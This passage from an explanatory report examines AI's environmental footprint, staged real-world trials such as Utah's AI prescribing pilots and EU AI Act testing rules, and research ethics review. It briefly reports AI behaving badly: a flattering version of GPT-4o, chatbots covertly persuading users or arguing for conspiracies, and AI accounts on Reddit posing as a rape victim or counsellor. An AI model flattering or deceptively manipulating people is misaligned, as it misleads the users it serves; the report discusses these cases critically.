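The energy figures for ordinary chat are nonetheless fairly reliable. Bahi adjusted the published estimates to a common boundary, and five that describe the default ChatGPT or Gemini model, or a similar large service, fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. These figures may soon be out of date, since Google reports that its median prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier.

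### Water, minerals and local effects

Unlike the climate effect of carbon dioxide emissions, the effect of using water depends on the location. Google's figure of 0.26 mL per prompt is an average across data centres, so it would be a poor guide for a town whose reservoir is low. As Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* points out, the figure also covers only water used on site, so it leaves out the water that power stations use. Saving water can increase energy use, because water lets data centres cool machines with less electricity.

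Mistral measured the depletion of minerals in *antimony equivalents*, which weight each material by its scarcity. A kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kg of antimony, and a kilogram of copper as a tiny fraction of a gram. One reply came to 0.16 mg and the whole model to 660 kg, equivalent to extracting about 280 kg of gold. These figures are rough because Mistral lacked a reliable inventory for AI chips and had to approximate the effects of making them. They also do not show who bears the harm. In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) object that checks on AI mostly cover harm from its use and overlook earlier stages, such as cobalt mining that pollutes land and relies on child labour.

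A data centre can also affect its neighbours' electricity bills and air. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover price increases caused by its data centres' demand where new power supply was not yet running. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) hoped energy experts would examine the promise closely. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the climate software company Watershed, reports that about 30% of planned data-centre capacity in the United States is to have its own power generation, and that nearly three-quarters of that would burn gas. People living beside a gas turbine breathe its exhaust even if each request causes little CO₂.

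A developer that builds its own data centre can assess the environmental effects beforehand. But a council that rents a model over the internet often cannot find out which data centre will process its tenants' questions, and the location may change from hour to hour.

### Rebound and the net effect

Suppose an AI heating controller should save a building 100 kWh a week but saves only 60, because the occupants respond to lower bills by turning up the heat. Economists call this a *rebound effect*:

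rebound = (1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving) × 100%

The rebound effect in this example is 40%. If it exceeds 100%, which is known as *backfire*, energy use rises. People may also spend the money they save on something else that uses energy. Estimates that include such indirect effects vary widely. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) reports a long-run rebound of about 38% for innovations in the oil industry, and cites a study of Spain that found 87%.

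AI has become much more efficient but uses more electricity in total. Hausfather notes that AI chips do about 150 times as much computation per unit of energy as in 2016, and sees the growth in use as a rebound effect. That is plausible, but models also became far more useful over those years, so demand would have grown somewhat even without the efficiency gains.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, tried to forecast the net effect outside data centres. For each sector of the US economy they calculated

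ΔE = αE[(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + E_new

E is the energy use that AI could affect, α is how far the sector adopts AI, η is the gain in efficiency, ε is the growth in activity caused by lower costs, and E_new is the energy that entirely new services use. If AI cuts the energy used per delivery by 20% and companies then make 25% more deliveries, total energy use stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

The model predicts that with full adoption, commercial buildings would save about 64 terawatt-hours a year, while industry would use 366 more and transport 328 more. The net increase of roughly 630 terawatt-hours (90% range about 150 to 1,200) is more than three times what US data centres used in 2023. No estimates of rebound from AI exist for these sectors, so He and colleagues took theirs from studies of other technologies and assumed that activity would respond most in industry and transport. The predicted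 increase depends heavily on those assumptions.

The best evidence that AI benefits the environment comes from narrow tools with measured savings. He and colleagues cite energy savings of 8% to 40% from AI building management, and of 8% to 10% from UPS's system for planning delivery routes. The review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) found that studies of AI in companies often report better environmental performance. It found no studies that explicitly tested whether AI strengthens polluting industries, and little research on rebound effects beyond theory. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) names some likely ways AI could strengthen those industries, such as cheaper oil and gas extraction and deep-sea mining.

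The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) examined prominent claims that AI helps the climate and concluded that most of them concerned traditional AI, not the generative AI behind chatbots, and tended to rest on weak evidence. The group has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is sound, because the energy saved by an AI building controller is not evidence that a chatbot helps the climate.

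A developer who claims a net benefit should therefore show it for the specific application. This is easiest where demand has little room to grow, as in an office that is already warm enough. A team could install a heating controller in a randomly chosen half of a city's offices and compare meter readings with the other half. This would capture the direct rebound but not the effects of what the owners do with the money they save. For the tenants' chatbot, if a drive to the housing office emits 1 kg of CO₂, one avoided trip would offset nearly 7,000 short answers. Before claiming that benefit, the council would have to show that the chatbot's users drive less.

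### What standards and laws require

The ISO standards explain how to carry out a life-cycle assessment but do not require one. More specific guidance includes the "Frugal AI" method from the French standards body AFNOR, which Mistral followed. According to BSR's *Managing AI's environmental impacts*, companies have not yet widely adopted any single approach.

European Union law goes further than voluntary standards. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, and separate rules require operators of larger data centres to report their energy and water use. From 2027, companies covered by revised reporting standards must disclose, where applicable, emissions from the cloud and data-centre services they buy. These duties apply to models, data centres and whole companies, and none of them requires the developer of a single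 application to measure its footprint per request before release or sets a limit on that footprint.

Companies that must report their emissions often lack the data. The Watershed white paper uses the example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. The estimated footprint is 13.4 tonnes of CO₂e based on spending, 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes based on the number of tokens, and 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes based on figures from the model's provider. Training makes up 32% to 56% of the footprint, depending on how many tokens the model will process in its lifetime, a figure no leading developer discloses.

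### Environmental cost as a matter for ethics review

In *Reimagining research ethics to include environmental sustainability*, Samuel and Richie (2022) argue that research ethics, which has traditionally dealt with risks to individuals, should also consider environmental harm. Their reason is that research causes carbon emissions and other environmental damage, and the resulting climate change endangers people's health. They apply their framework to data-intensive health research. On this view, a committee that asks whether a blood test could hurt a volunteer should also ask whether a study needs so much computing.

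*Defending and Defining Environmental Responsibilities for the Health Research Sector* supports such a duty even though nobody has shown that health research does substantial ecological harm. It allows an exception for valuable studies that could not reduce their impact without becoming scientifically invalid, provided the harm is not severe.

One objection is that committee members know about consent and clinical risk, not about server loads or carbon accounting. Skapetis, Nicholl and Hansen (2024), in *Consideration of Sustainability When Approving Human Medical Research*, found little existing guidance to help them. Researchers may not be able to help them either. In *Responsibility for the Environmental Impact of Data-Intensive Research*, British health researchers said they had thought little about the subject and had little control over the computers they used. Training and simple tools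 could partly solve this. Skapetis and colleagues offer an evaluation form that was already being piloted, and *Ethical and social difficulties of addressing environmental harms related to health research* describes carbon calculators for people who train machine-learning models.

The objection that a committee sees one project at a time is harder to answer. *Anticipate impacts*, the Alan Turing Institute's guidance for AI projects, warns that a project with moderate energy use may contribute to a significant impact when combined with similar projects. A committee that judges each project separately could reasonably approve them all.

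Committees also review projects at the wrong time. By the time a council asks to try a chatbot on tenants, the developer has already trained the model. The trial may cause a few hundred grams of CO₂ emissions a day, and most of the remaining emissions result from general release, which the committee does not approve. American boards are also meant to disregard the long-range effects of that release.

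A committee could still ask why a team needs a large model or an agent when a smaller model would do. That choice can change energy use many times over, and questioning it takes no expertise in carbon accounting. Decisions about total energy use are better made by whoever buys computing for a whole institution. The British researchers mostly passed the responsibility to their institutions, and Mistral suggests that public bodies include model size and efficiency in their purchasing criteria. A university or council that buys for hundreds of projects can add up their electricity use and demand figures from a supplier before signing the contract.

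## Supervised trials in real use

In a supervised trial, people act on the software's output. For example, patients take medicine that it prescribes, or tenants send letters that it drafts. The results predict the effects of general release better than laboratory results do, but mistakes can hurt people. Someone has to decide how many people to expose at first, what evidence justifies exposing more, and when to stop.

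### The comparison with drug trials

Drug developers make these decisions in phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose safe enough to study further. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and to look for common side effects. In phase 3, they usually assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment and measure the benefit. If a regulator approves the drug, monitoring continues, because even a large trial can miss rare harms.

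This order suits AI applications well. A tenants' chatbot might go first to 50 tenants, with a housing adviser checking every message before it is sent. It might then go to a randomly chosen half of 2,000 tenants, and finally to everyone, while the council keeps counting missed deadlines. If the council releases the chatbot because nothing went wrong among the first 50 tenants, it has done the equivalent of phase 1 and skipped phase 3, so it does not know whether the chatbot helps anyone.

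The comparison is also weaker because a drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial, while the supplier of a language model may replace it at any time. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that this can change how a product behaves even if the product's own code hasn't changed. A system that passes its tests can therefore get worse later.

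Dose is also hard to define. A doctor can prescribe 50 milligrams twice a day, but a chatbot's dose could be the minutes spent using it, the number of messages or the share of its advice that a person follows. Users mostly choose their own dose, so the ChatGPT experiment by MIT and OpenAI could not show whether heavy use caused loneliness.

The effects of an AI application depend on the setting much more than those of most drugs do. The revised Epic sepsis model, for example, needed very different alert thresholds in different health systems. So a good result in one hospital is weaker evidence about the next than it would be for an antibiotic.

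Software also spreads faster than a drug. A faulty update can reach every user on the same day, before monitoring has found a problem. But a developer can withdraw the update almost as quickly, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o, whereas a drugmaker can't recall doses that patients have already taken.

### Trials that allow updates

Kelly and colleagues recommend keeping one version of the model throughout a trial. This works for a few weeks, but after a year the team may have good evidence about a model that nobody would still choose. A ban on changes would also delay safety fixes.

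If the team allows updates and analyses each version separately, it soon runs short of participants. Suppose a trial has 392 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and the developer replaces the model five times. Each of the six versions then has about 65 people per group. The smallest effect the trial can reliably detect for any one version rises to 0.2 × √6, or about 0.49 standard deviations. Combining all six versions restores the trial's power, but the result is useful only if later updates resemble the earlier ones.

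Another approach is to agree in advance which changes may go ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for AI medical devices. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

A trial could use a similar plan. Zhou recommends *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests after a change to check whether anything got worse. The team behind the tenants' chatbot might rerun 500 questions before each update. If no answer about a deadline got worse, the update goes ahead. Otherwise, the trial returns to the stage at which an adviser checks every message. This rule would catch new factual errors but could miss a change in tone that makes tenants trust the chatbot too much, so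 the team should also watch some tenants use each major version.

Medical researchers also use *platform trials*, in which they compare several treatments with a shared control group and add or drop treatments as the trial goes on. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments this way. A council could assign new tenants at random to the current chatbot, the updated one or the usual service. Because rents and court delays change, a fair trial should compare each version only with tenants who joined the control group in the same period. This method needs a steady supply of new participants, which a small council may not have.

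### Stopping rules

A stopping rule needs a threshold, and choosing one involves a trade-off. Suppose 5% of tenants normally miss a deadline, and a council gives a chatbot to 100 tenants. The council decides in advance to suspend the trial if a certain number of them miss a deadline. The table shows the chance that the trial stops under three versions of the rule.

| Missed deadlines that stop the trial | Chatbot has no effect (5% miss) | Chatbot doubles the risk (10%) | Chatbot triples the risk (15%) |
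|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 13% | 79% | 99% |
| 10 or more | 3% | 55% | 94% |
| 12 or more | 0.4% | 30% | 84% |

With only 100 tenants, no version reliably detects a doubled risk without often stopping harmless trials. A trial of this size that finishes without being stopped therefore does not prove safety.

Checking the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If researchers look at the data five times during a trial and apply the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Researchers running large drug trials therefore set stricter thresholds for early checks. They also have a separate data monitoring committee review the interim results, since they may be too invested in the trial to stop it themselves.

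One case of a very serious harm may be enough to pause a trial. In Utah's AI prescribing pilots, a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure triggers an immediate pause, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The company must report the event within 24 hours. Such a rule leaves less room for argument than there was in Amsterdam, where the project's manager wanted to continue the pilot that an official had stopped. But the rule works only for harms that someone notices and links to the software, and a patient who stops using a cream because it irritates her skin may never tell anyone.

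### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox in which the state can set aside one of its rules for one company and one product. The exemption lasts up to 12 months at first, and the state can extend it twice by 12 months each time. Both the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the profession must sign the agreement.

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, give basic health information and upload photographs of their faces. The system then recommends a treatment, but only from preapproved options for the skin. It must block or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases.

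Physicians check less as the pilot grows, but the published accounts of how much less do not agree.

| Stage | Press accounts | State's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| 2 | The AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day | Physicians review prescriptions afterwards, every week |
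| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Physicians audit at least 10% every month |

The press accounts also differ from each other on when the second stage ends. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, puts the end at the 500th patient, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that it covers 500 patients beyond those in the first. Before the first stage can end, the state also requires that physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and that the system has not missed a single *hard stop*, a case it was supposed to block or hand over.

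### What the stages can and cannot detect

The first stage is good at catching frequent and obvious errors before they reach a patient, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common those errors are. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be up to 3%, by the rule of three. With 600 patients and no serious harm, that upper limit falls to 0.5%.

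Agreement between the physician and the AI is also an imperfect measure of safety. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may approve it out of habit, particularly after 80 sensible ones in a row. The physician also works largely from what the patient told the system, and the Oxford study of medical advice found that people often leave out important details. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, the AI and the physician may agree on the wrong treatment.

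Having two independent doctors would help with the first problem, if each decides before seeing what the AI or the other doctor chose. The state could then compare how often doctors agree with the AI to how often they agree with each other. If they agree with each other on only 90% of acne cases but with the AI on 95%, that would suggest they are deferring to it.

The last stage is the weakest at finding isolated errors. If physicians review a random 10% of prescriptions, any single bad one has a 10% chance of being in the sample. The chance that they see at least one of *k* bad prescriptions is

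1 − 0.9ᵏ

With seven bad prescriptions, the chance is 52%, and it takes 29 to raise it above 95%. The state also requires immediate review of every reported adverse event, but this helps only if patients notice a problem and complain. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that staged designs like this make human review episodic instead of continuous. That is fair, but continuous review would remove most of the saving in physicians' time that the pilots are meant to test.

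Utah's trial resembles a phase 1 drug study that gets larger, with monitoring. It has no control group, so none of its stages measures benefit. Mild acne often improves by itself, and patients who pay for an app may differ from those who wait for a dermatologist. Nolla checks on its patients every week, so it will know how many improve, but not how many would have improved without the app. Utah could find out by offering the app at random to half of the people who apply and comparing the two groups three months later.

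### What an earlier pilot found

Utah has published some results from an older pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Patients choose from about 190 medicines and pay $4. In phase 1, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase 2, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in phase 3, physicians check random samples.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued a short progress report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated every disagreement between its system and the physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence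 of benefits because it had scheduled most of the benefit measurements for later phases.

Later figures make the tool look less useful. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that journalists obtained from the state, showing that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September 2026 and the AI completed fewer than 600. The safeguards may have passed difficult cases to people as intended, or the tool may not suit most requests. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. If the 97% covers only the requests that the AI completed, it gives the state no information about the other three-quarters.

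The state also tightened the rules during the pilot. Originally, Doctronic could move to phase 2 after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of blood pressure pills are weak evidence of how the AI will handle asthma inhalers. It also slows the pilot down a great deal. If the state counts the AI's completed requests, at most two groups could have reached 250 by the end of September, whereas the whole list would have qualified under the original rule.

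### Who supervised the supervisors

The Doctronic pilot started a dispute about who should have approved it. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and asked the state to suspend the program immediately.

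The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that physicians were still approving every refill, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This answered the board's worry about phase 1 but not its main worry about what would follow. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the five-member board overseeing the program consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

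The medical board now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the office, and its members helped plan the Nolla pilot. Independent clinicians also review each proposal. The steps the office lists do not include review by a research ethics committee, although the office describes the pilots as a way to gather evidence and the company is trying something unproven on patients.

A state sandbox also has legal limits. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so the Nolla system may still need the FDA's permission as a medical device. The sandbox does not shield companies from liability either. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, patients can still sue for malpractice, and the company must either have insurance that covers the AI's errors or insure itself.

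### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

Articles 57 to 59 of the European Union's AI Act set general rules for running such trials in sandboxes. A national authority agrees a plan with the developer, supervises the work and writes a report at the end. A developer who follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but stays liable for any damage. Article 59 allows some reuse of personal data for AI projects in the public interest.

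Developers can also test outside a sandbox, under the EU AI Act's *Article 60*. It covers *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and access to public services. A program that decides whether tenants qualify for housing help would probably count as high-risk, but a chatbot that only gives them general advice might not. The procedure works like this:

1. The developer writes a testing plan that sets out the aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring, and sends it to the national *market surveillance authority*, the body that enforces product rules.
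2. The authority approves or rejects the test. If it does not answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the test as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
3. The developer registers the test in an EU database. Tests in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that is closed to the public.
4. The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more by notifying the authority and explaining why.
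5. Participants give informed consent and can leave at any time without giving a reason. The developer must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
6. Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.
7. The developer reports any serious incident and fixes the problem at once. If it cannot, it must suspend or end the test. It is liable for damage under the ordinary laws.

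The authority can inspect a test without warning. These are substantial protections, and drug trials could not meet the requirement of reversibility. That requirement suits some applications much better than others. An office can reverse a wrong decision about a benefit and pay the arrears, but it cannot always undo the result of advice. If a chatbot tells a tenant to ignore a court letter and she loses her home, disregarding the advice afterwards will not help her.

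The EU's list of what test participants must be told is shorter than the list for American research. The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires developers to explain the test's purpose, conditions and length, any "possible inconvenience", the right to refuse or leave, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and whom to contact. It does not expressly require them to describe risks, expected benefits or alternatives, all of which appear on an American consent form. According to the Act's *Recital 141*, agreeing to a test is also separate from agreeing to the use of one's personal data, so a participant may have to consider two requests.

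Police forces can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. This might apply to a system that looks for wanted people in a crowd, since nobody could ask the whole crowd first. Without consent, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards. If read strictly, this rule permits little more than running the system without acting on its results, because stopping an innocent person on the system's advice would be a negative effect. People tested in secret would find it hard to object if a force read the rule more loosely.

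Article 60 does not require a research ethics committee, though its third paragraph leaves in place any ethical review that other EU or national law demands. The market surveillance authority checks a list of conditions that does not include whether the knowledge gained is worth the risk, which is the central question for an American review board. Approval by silence makes the difference larger, because an overworked authority can let a test start without anyone having read the plan, whereas an American board has to vote.

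### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended these rules and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Article 60 originally covered only the high-risk uses listed in one annex to the Act. It now also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, although other laws on testing those products still apply. For vehicles, aircraft and ships, which mostly have their own rules, member states may allow real-world tests if they first adopt a framework and notify the European Commission. In a sandbox, the developer can now include the real-world testing plan in the main sandbox plan instead of writing a separate one.

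The amendment also moved several dates. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, each country now has until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one sandbox. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. The EU's AI Office may also open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, because the delay concerns a different chapter of the Act. Before the amendment passed, another law firm, Taylor Wessing, noted that the exact requirements for a testing plan depended on rules the Commission had not yet adopted.

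Outsiders have no easy way to find out whether anyone has registered a test, because under Article 71 only the authorities and the Commission can see entries for real-world tests unless the developer agrees to publish them. Medicine, by contrast, has public trial registers, which let outsiders notice when a company tests a drug and never reports the result.

Developers also have little reason to use the procedure yet, because it requires more paperwork than releasing a product does. Until December 2027, a company can put a new hiring tool on the European market without meeting the Act's duties for high-risk systems, although the Act's bans and other laws still apply. A company that only wants to test the same tool on real applicants has to meet every condition in Article 60.

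### Testing by American federal agencies

The United States has no general law like Article 60, but the federal government has rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment and test the system in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and give people a way to appeal. If a supplier will not share its model or data, the agency can test the system by sending it queries and examining the answers.

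Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the systems that fell short, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum also relaxes the requirements for small, short pilots if the same officer certifies and tracks them and people can opt in where possible. This makes sense for a trial meant to produce the missing evidence, but people affected by a pilot may have less protection than people affected by the finished system, whereas medicine protects research participants more than ordinary patients.

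Compliance is hard to judge from outside. Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with entries on risk management for the high-impact ones, but they write those entries themselves. An entry that records a test does not show whether the agency asked the system 50 questions or followed 5,000 claimants for six months. The memorandum does not require an independent body to approve the test beforehand, so the office that wants the system can also decide whether it has been tested enough.

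## What research ethics committees cover, and how well they work

A research ethics committee has no set role in Utah's prescribing pilots or under Article 60 of the EU AI Act. Most other tests of AI applications can also start without committee review. Whether a committee reviews a test depends first on who pays for it, what the testers want to learn and what information they collect, and only then on the test's risks.

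### The reach of the Common Rule

The Common Rule covers research on people only if a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates it. Its definition of research expressly includes testing and evaluation, so a chatbot trial can qualify if its designers want knowledge that applies beyond their own case. The rule excludes some activities, including journalism, public health surveillance and collecting information solely for criminal investigations. A police force that tries out an AI tool on its own cases could therefore fall outside the rule even if it uses a federal grant.

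Under the rule, a change that researchers make to a person's environment for research purposes counts as an intervention, even if they never meet the person. Changing what appears on someone's screen would probably qualify. But if a chatbot trial lengthens the queue at a housing office, a tenant who waits longer is not a human subject unless the investigators obtain information about her.

The funding condition leaves out most company research, with some exceptions. The FDA's own rules require board review for trials of drugs and many medical devices, whoever pays for them. Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state, and many universities review all their research on people as a matter of policy. Conversely, the head of a federal agency can waive the Common Rule for particular projects if the alternative procedures follow the Belmont principles.

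When a board does review a test, it should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The Justice Department's version of the rule, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), contains the same restriction.

As a result, the board weighs risks and benefits unevenly. A board reviewing a study of persuasive chatbots may count the value of understanding persuasion, but not the chance that a political party will use the findings to mislead voters. There is a good argument for the restriction, since without it a board could block a study of policing or welfare because its members feared the political consequences. But the main worry about a pre-deployment test is often what will happen if the test succeeds and the developer releases the application to millions of people.

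### Four tests under the rule

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a university trial with 3,160 registered voters in three American states. The participants used a specially built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight, some of them used a version that looked for natural openings to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They had agreed to take part in a study, but the chatbot did not reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

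The review boards at Yale and Columbia declared the study exempt. The exemption for brief, harmless behavioural experiments with consenting adults seems to fit best. It allows deception if participants agree beforehand to be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purpose of the research. The study arguably was not brief, since its short exchanges about basic income continued over eight weeks.

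The risk turned out to be small, though the boards could not have known this in advance. The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The effect was small partly because basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the people who had the version with hidden arguments.

Exempt studies can still protect their participants. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI model argued for conspiracy theories. MIT's committee declared the studies exempt, but participants still gave consent, were told beforehand that the information might be inaccurate, and received a correction before they left. British researchers went through a stricter process for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), obtaining approval from both an Oxford University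 committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute.

OpenAI used its own money to A/B test the flattering version of GPT-4o on some of its users. The Common Rule does not cover company-funded product tests like this. Even with a federal grant, OpenAI could argue that the rule did not apply because the test was meant to improve ChatGPT, not to produce general knowledge. A federally funded university that ran the same test on the same people in order to publish the results would have to submit the plan to its ethics board, or at least establish that the study was exempt.

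Under the rule, a project that trains a model on public posts may have no human subjects, because the developer does not interact with the people who wrote the posts and collects nothing private. If the developer records who they are, the rule still exempts secondary research on publicly available information. Britain requires no ethics approval for research on social media data, according to WHO, but India requires review for research that uses health datasets.

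WHO doubts that such data are as harmless as the exemptions assume, because an analyst can combine sources to identify people or infer things about their health. It is also unclear whether the workers who label the data count as human participants. Few researchers seem to ask a committee. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". Review may not prevent harm even when researchers seek it. In one case the article describes, researchers reported ethical approval for a paper but later retracted the paper because it had distressed the online community they studied.

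A hospital that installs a sepsis alarm and checks whether its own patients get antibiotics sooner is improving its own care. If it designs the project to find out whether such alarms work in hospitals generally, it is doing research. The patients, the alarm and the risks could be identical in both cases. Under HHS guidance, a plan to publish is not enough by itself to make a quality project research, so the hospital has to judge for itself what the project is intended to do.

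A dispute over whether a project needs ethics review can interrupt useful work. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes a project in more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Staff followed five simple steps, such as washing their hands, whenever they inserted a catheter into a large vein. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero. The review board at Johns Hopkins University had considered the project exempt. In 2007, the HHS office that enforces the Common Rule disagreed, and data collection stopped. After a public outcry, the office allowed the work to continue in 2008, reasoning that the hospitals were now only improving care.

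### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The gap between company testing and university research became a public scandal in 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The paper described an experiment that Facebook had run on 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. The company had hidden some positive posts from some users' news feeds and some negative posts from others'. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words themselves, a difference of about 0.1%.

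Kramer worked at Facebook, while his co-authors had been at Cornell University. Cornell's committee did not review the experiment beforehand. It considered the matter only after Facebook had collected the data, and concluded that the Cornell researcher "was not directly engaged in human research". According to WHO, the university regarded the work as analysis of existing data. Yet the published paper lists the Cornell authors among those who designed the experiment.

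Cornell's reading may have been legally correct, but it meant that no independent body reviewed the most sensitive step, changing what people saw to affect their mood. Facebook said it had reviewed the study internally. It did not tell the affected users afterwards, and WHO doubts that the company's data policy at the time gave it even formal consent.

A committee at Cornell could not have stopped Facebook from changing its own news feed, but it could have told the university's researchers not to help design the experiment or put their names to it. That might have mattered to a company that wanted a scientific publication. In a later editorial expression of concern, the journal accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but noted that the company's methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. Facebook announced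 a new internal review process in October 2014. The government kept the Common Rule's link to federal funding when it revised the rule in 2017, so a company could still run the same experiment without going to a board.

### The University of Zurich and Reddit

A committee did see the second experiment in advance, and raised the right problems. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to post comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. Neither the forum's members nor its volunteer moderators knew about the experiment, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

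Some of the AI accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used a second model to guess the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions to this model, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

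The researchers had approached the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024 about a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. One of the project's four studies would use AI agents in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

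If the researchers had followed the third piece of advice, they could not have run the experiment as they did. But the advice was not legally binding, and they went ahead. Their draft paper nonetheless described the study as approved by the committee. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, the moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting it again. An American board would have had to approve such a change first, if the study required its approval.

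It was also unclear who was responsible for the experiment. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study. Zurich's data protection commissioner could not at first tell whether to investigate the university or individuals. A committee whose authority depends on employment loses oversight of a project when its leader changes jobs, even if the plan stays the same.

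The researchers told the moderators what they had done only after collecting the data. They argued that telling them beforehand would have made the study impossible, and that the study's importance justified breaking the rules. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university at first took a similar view, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings.

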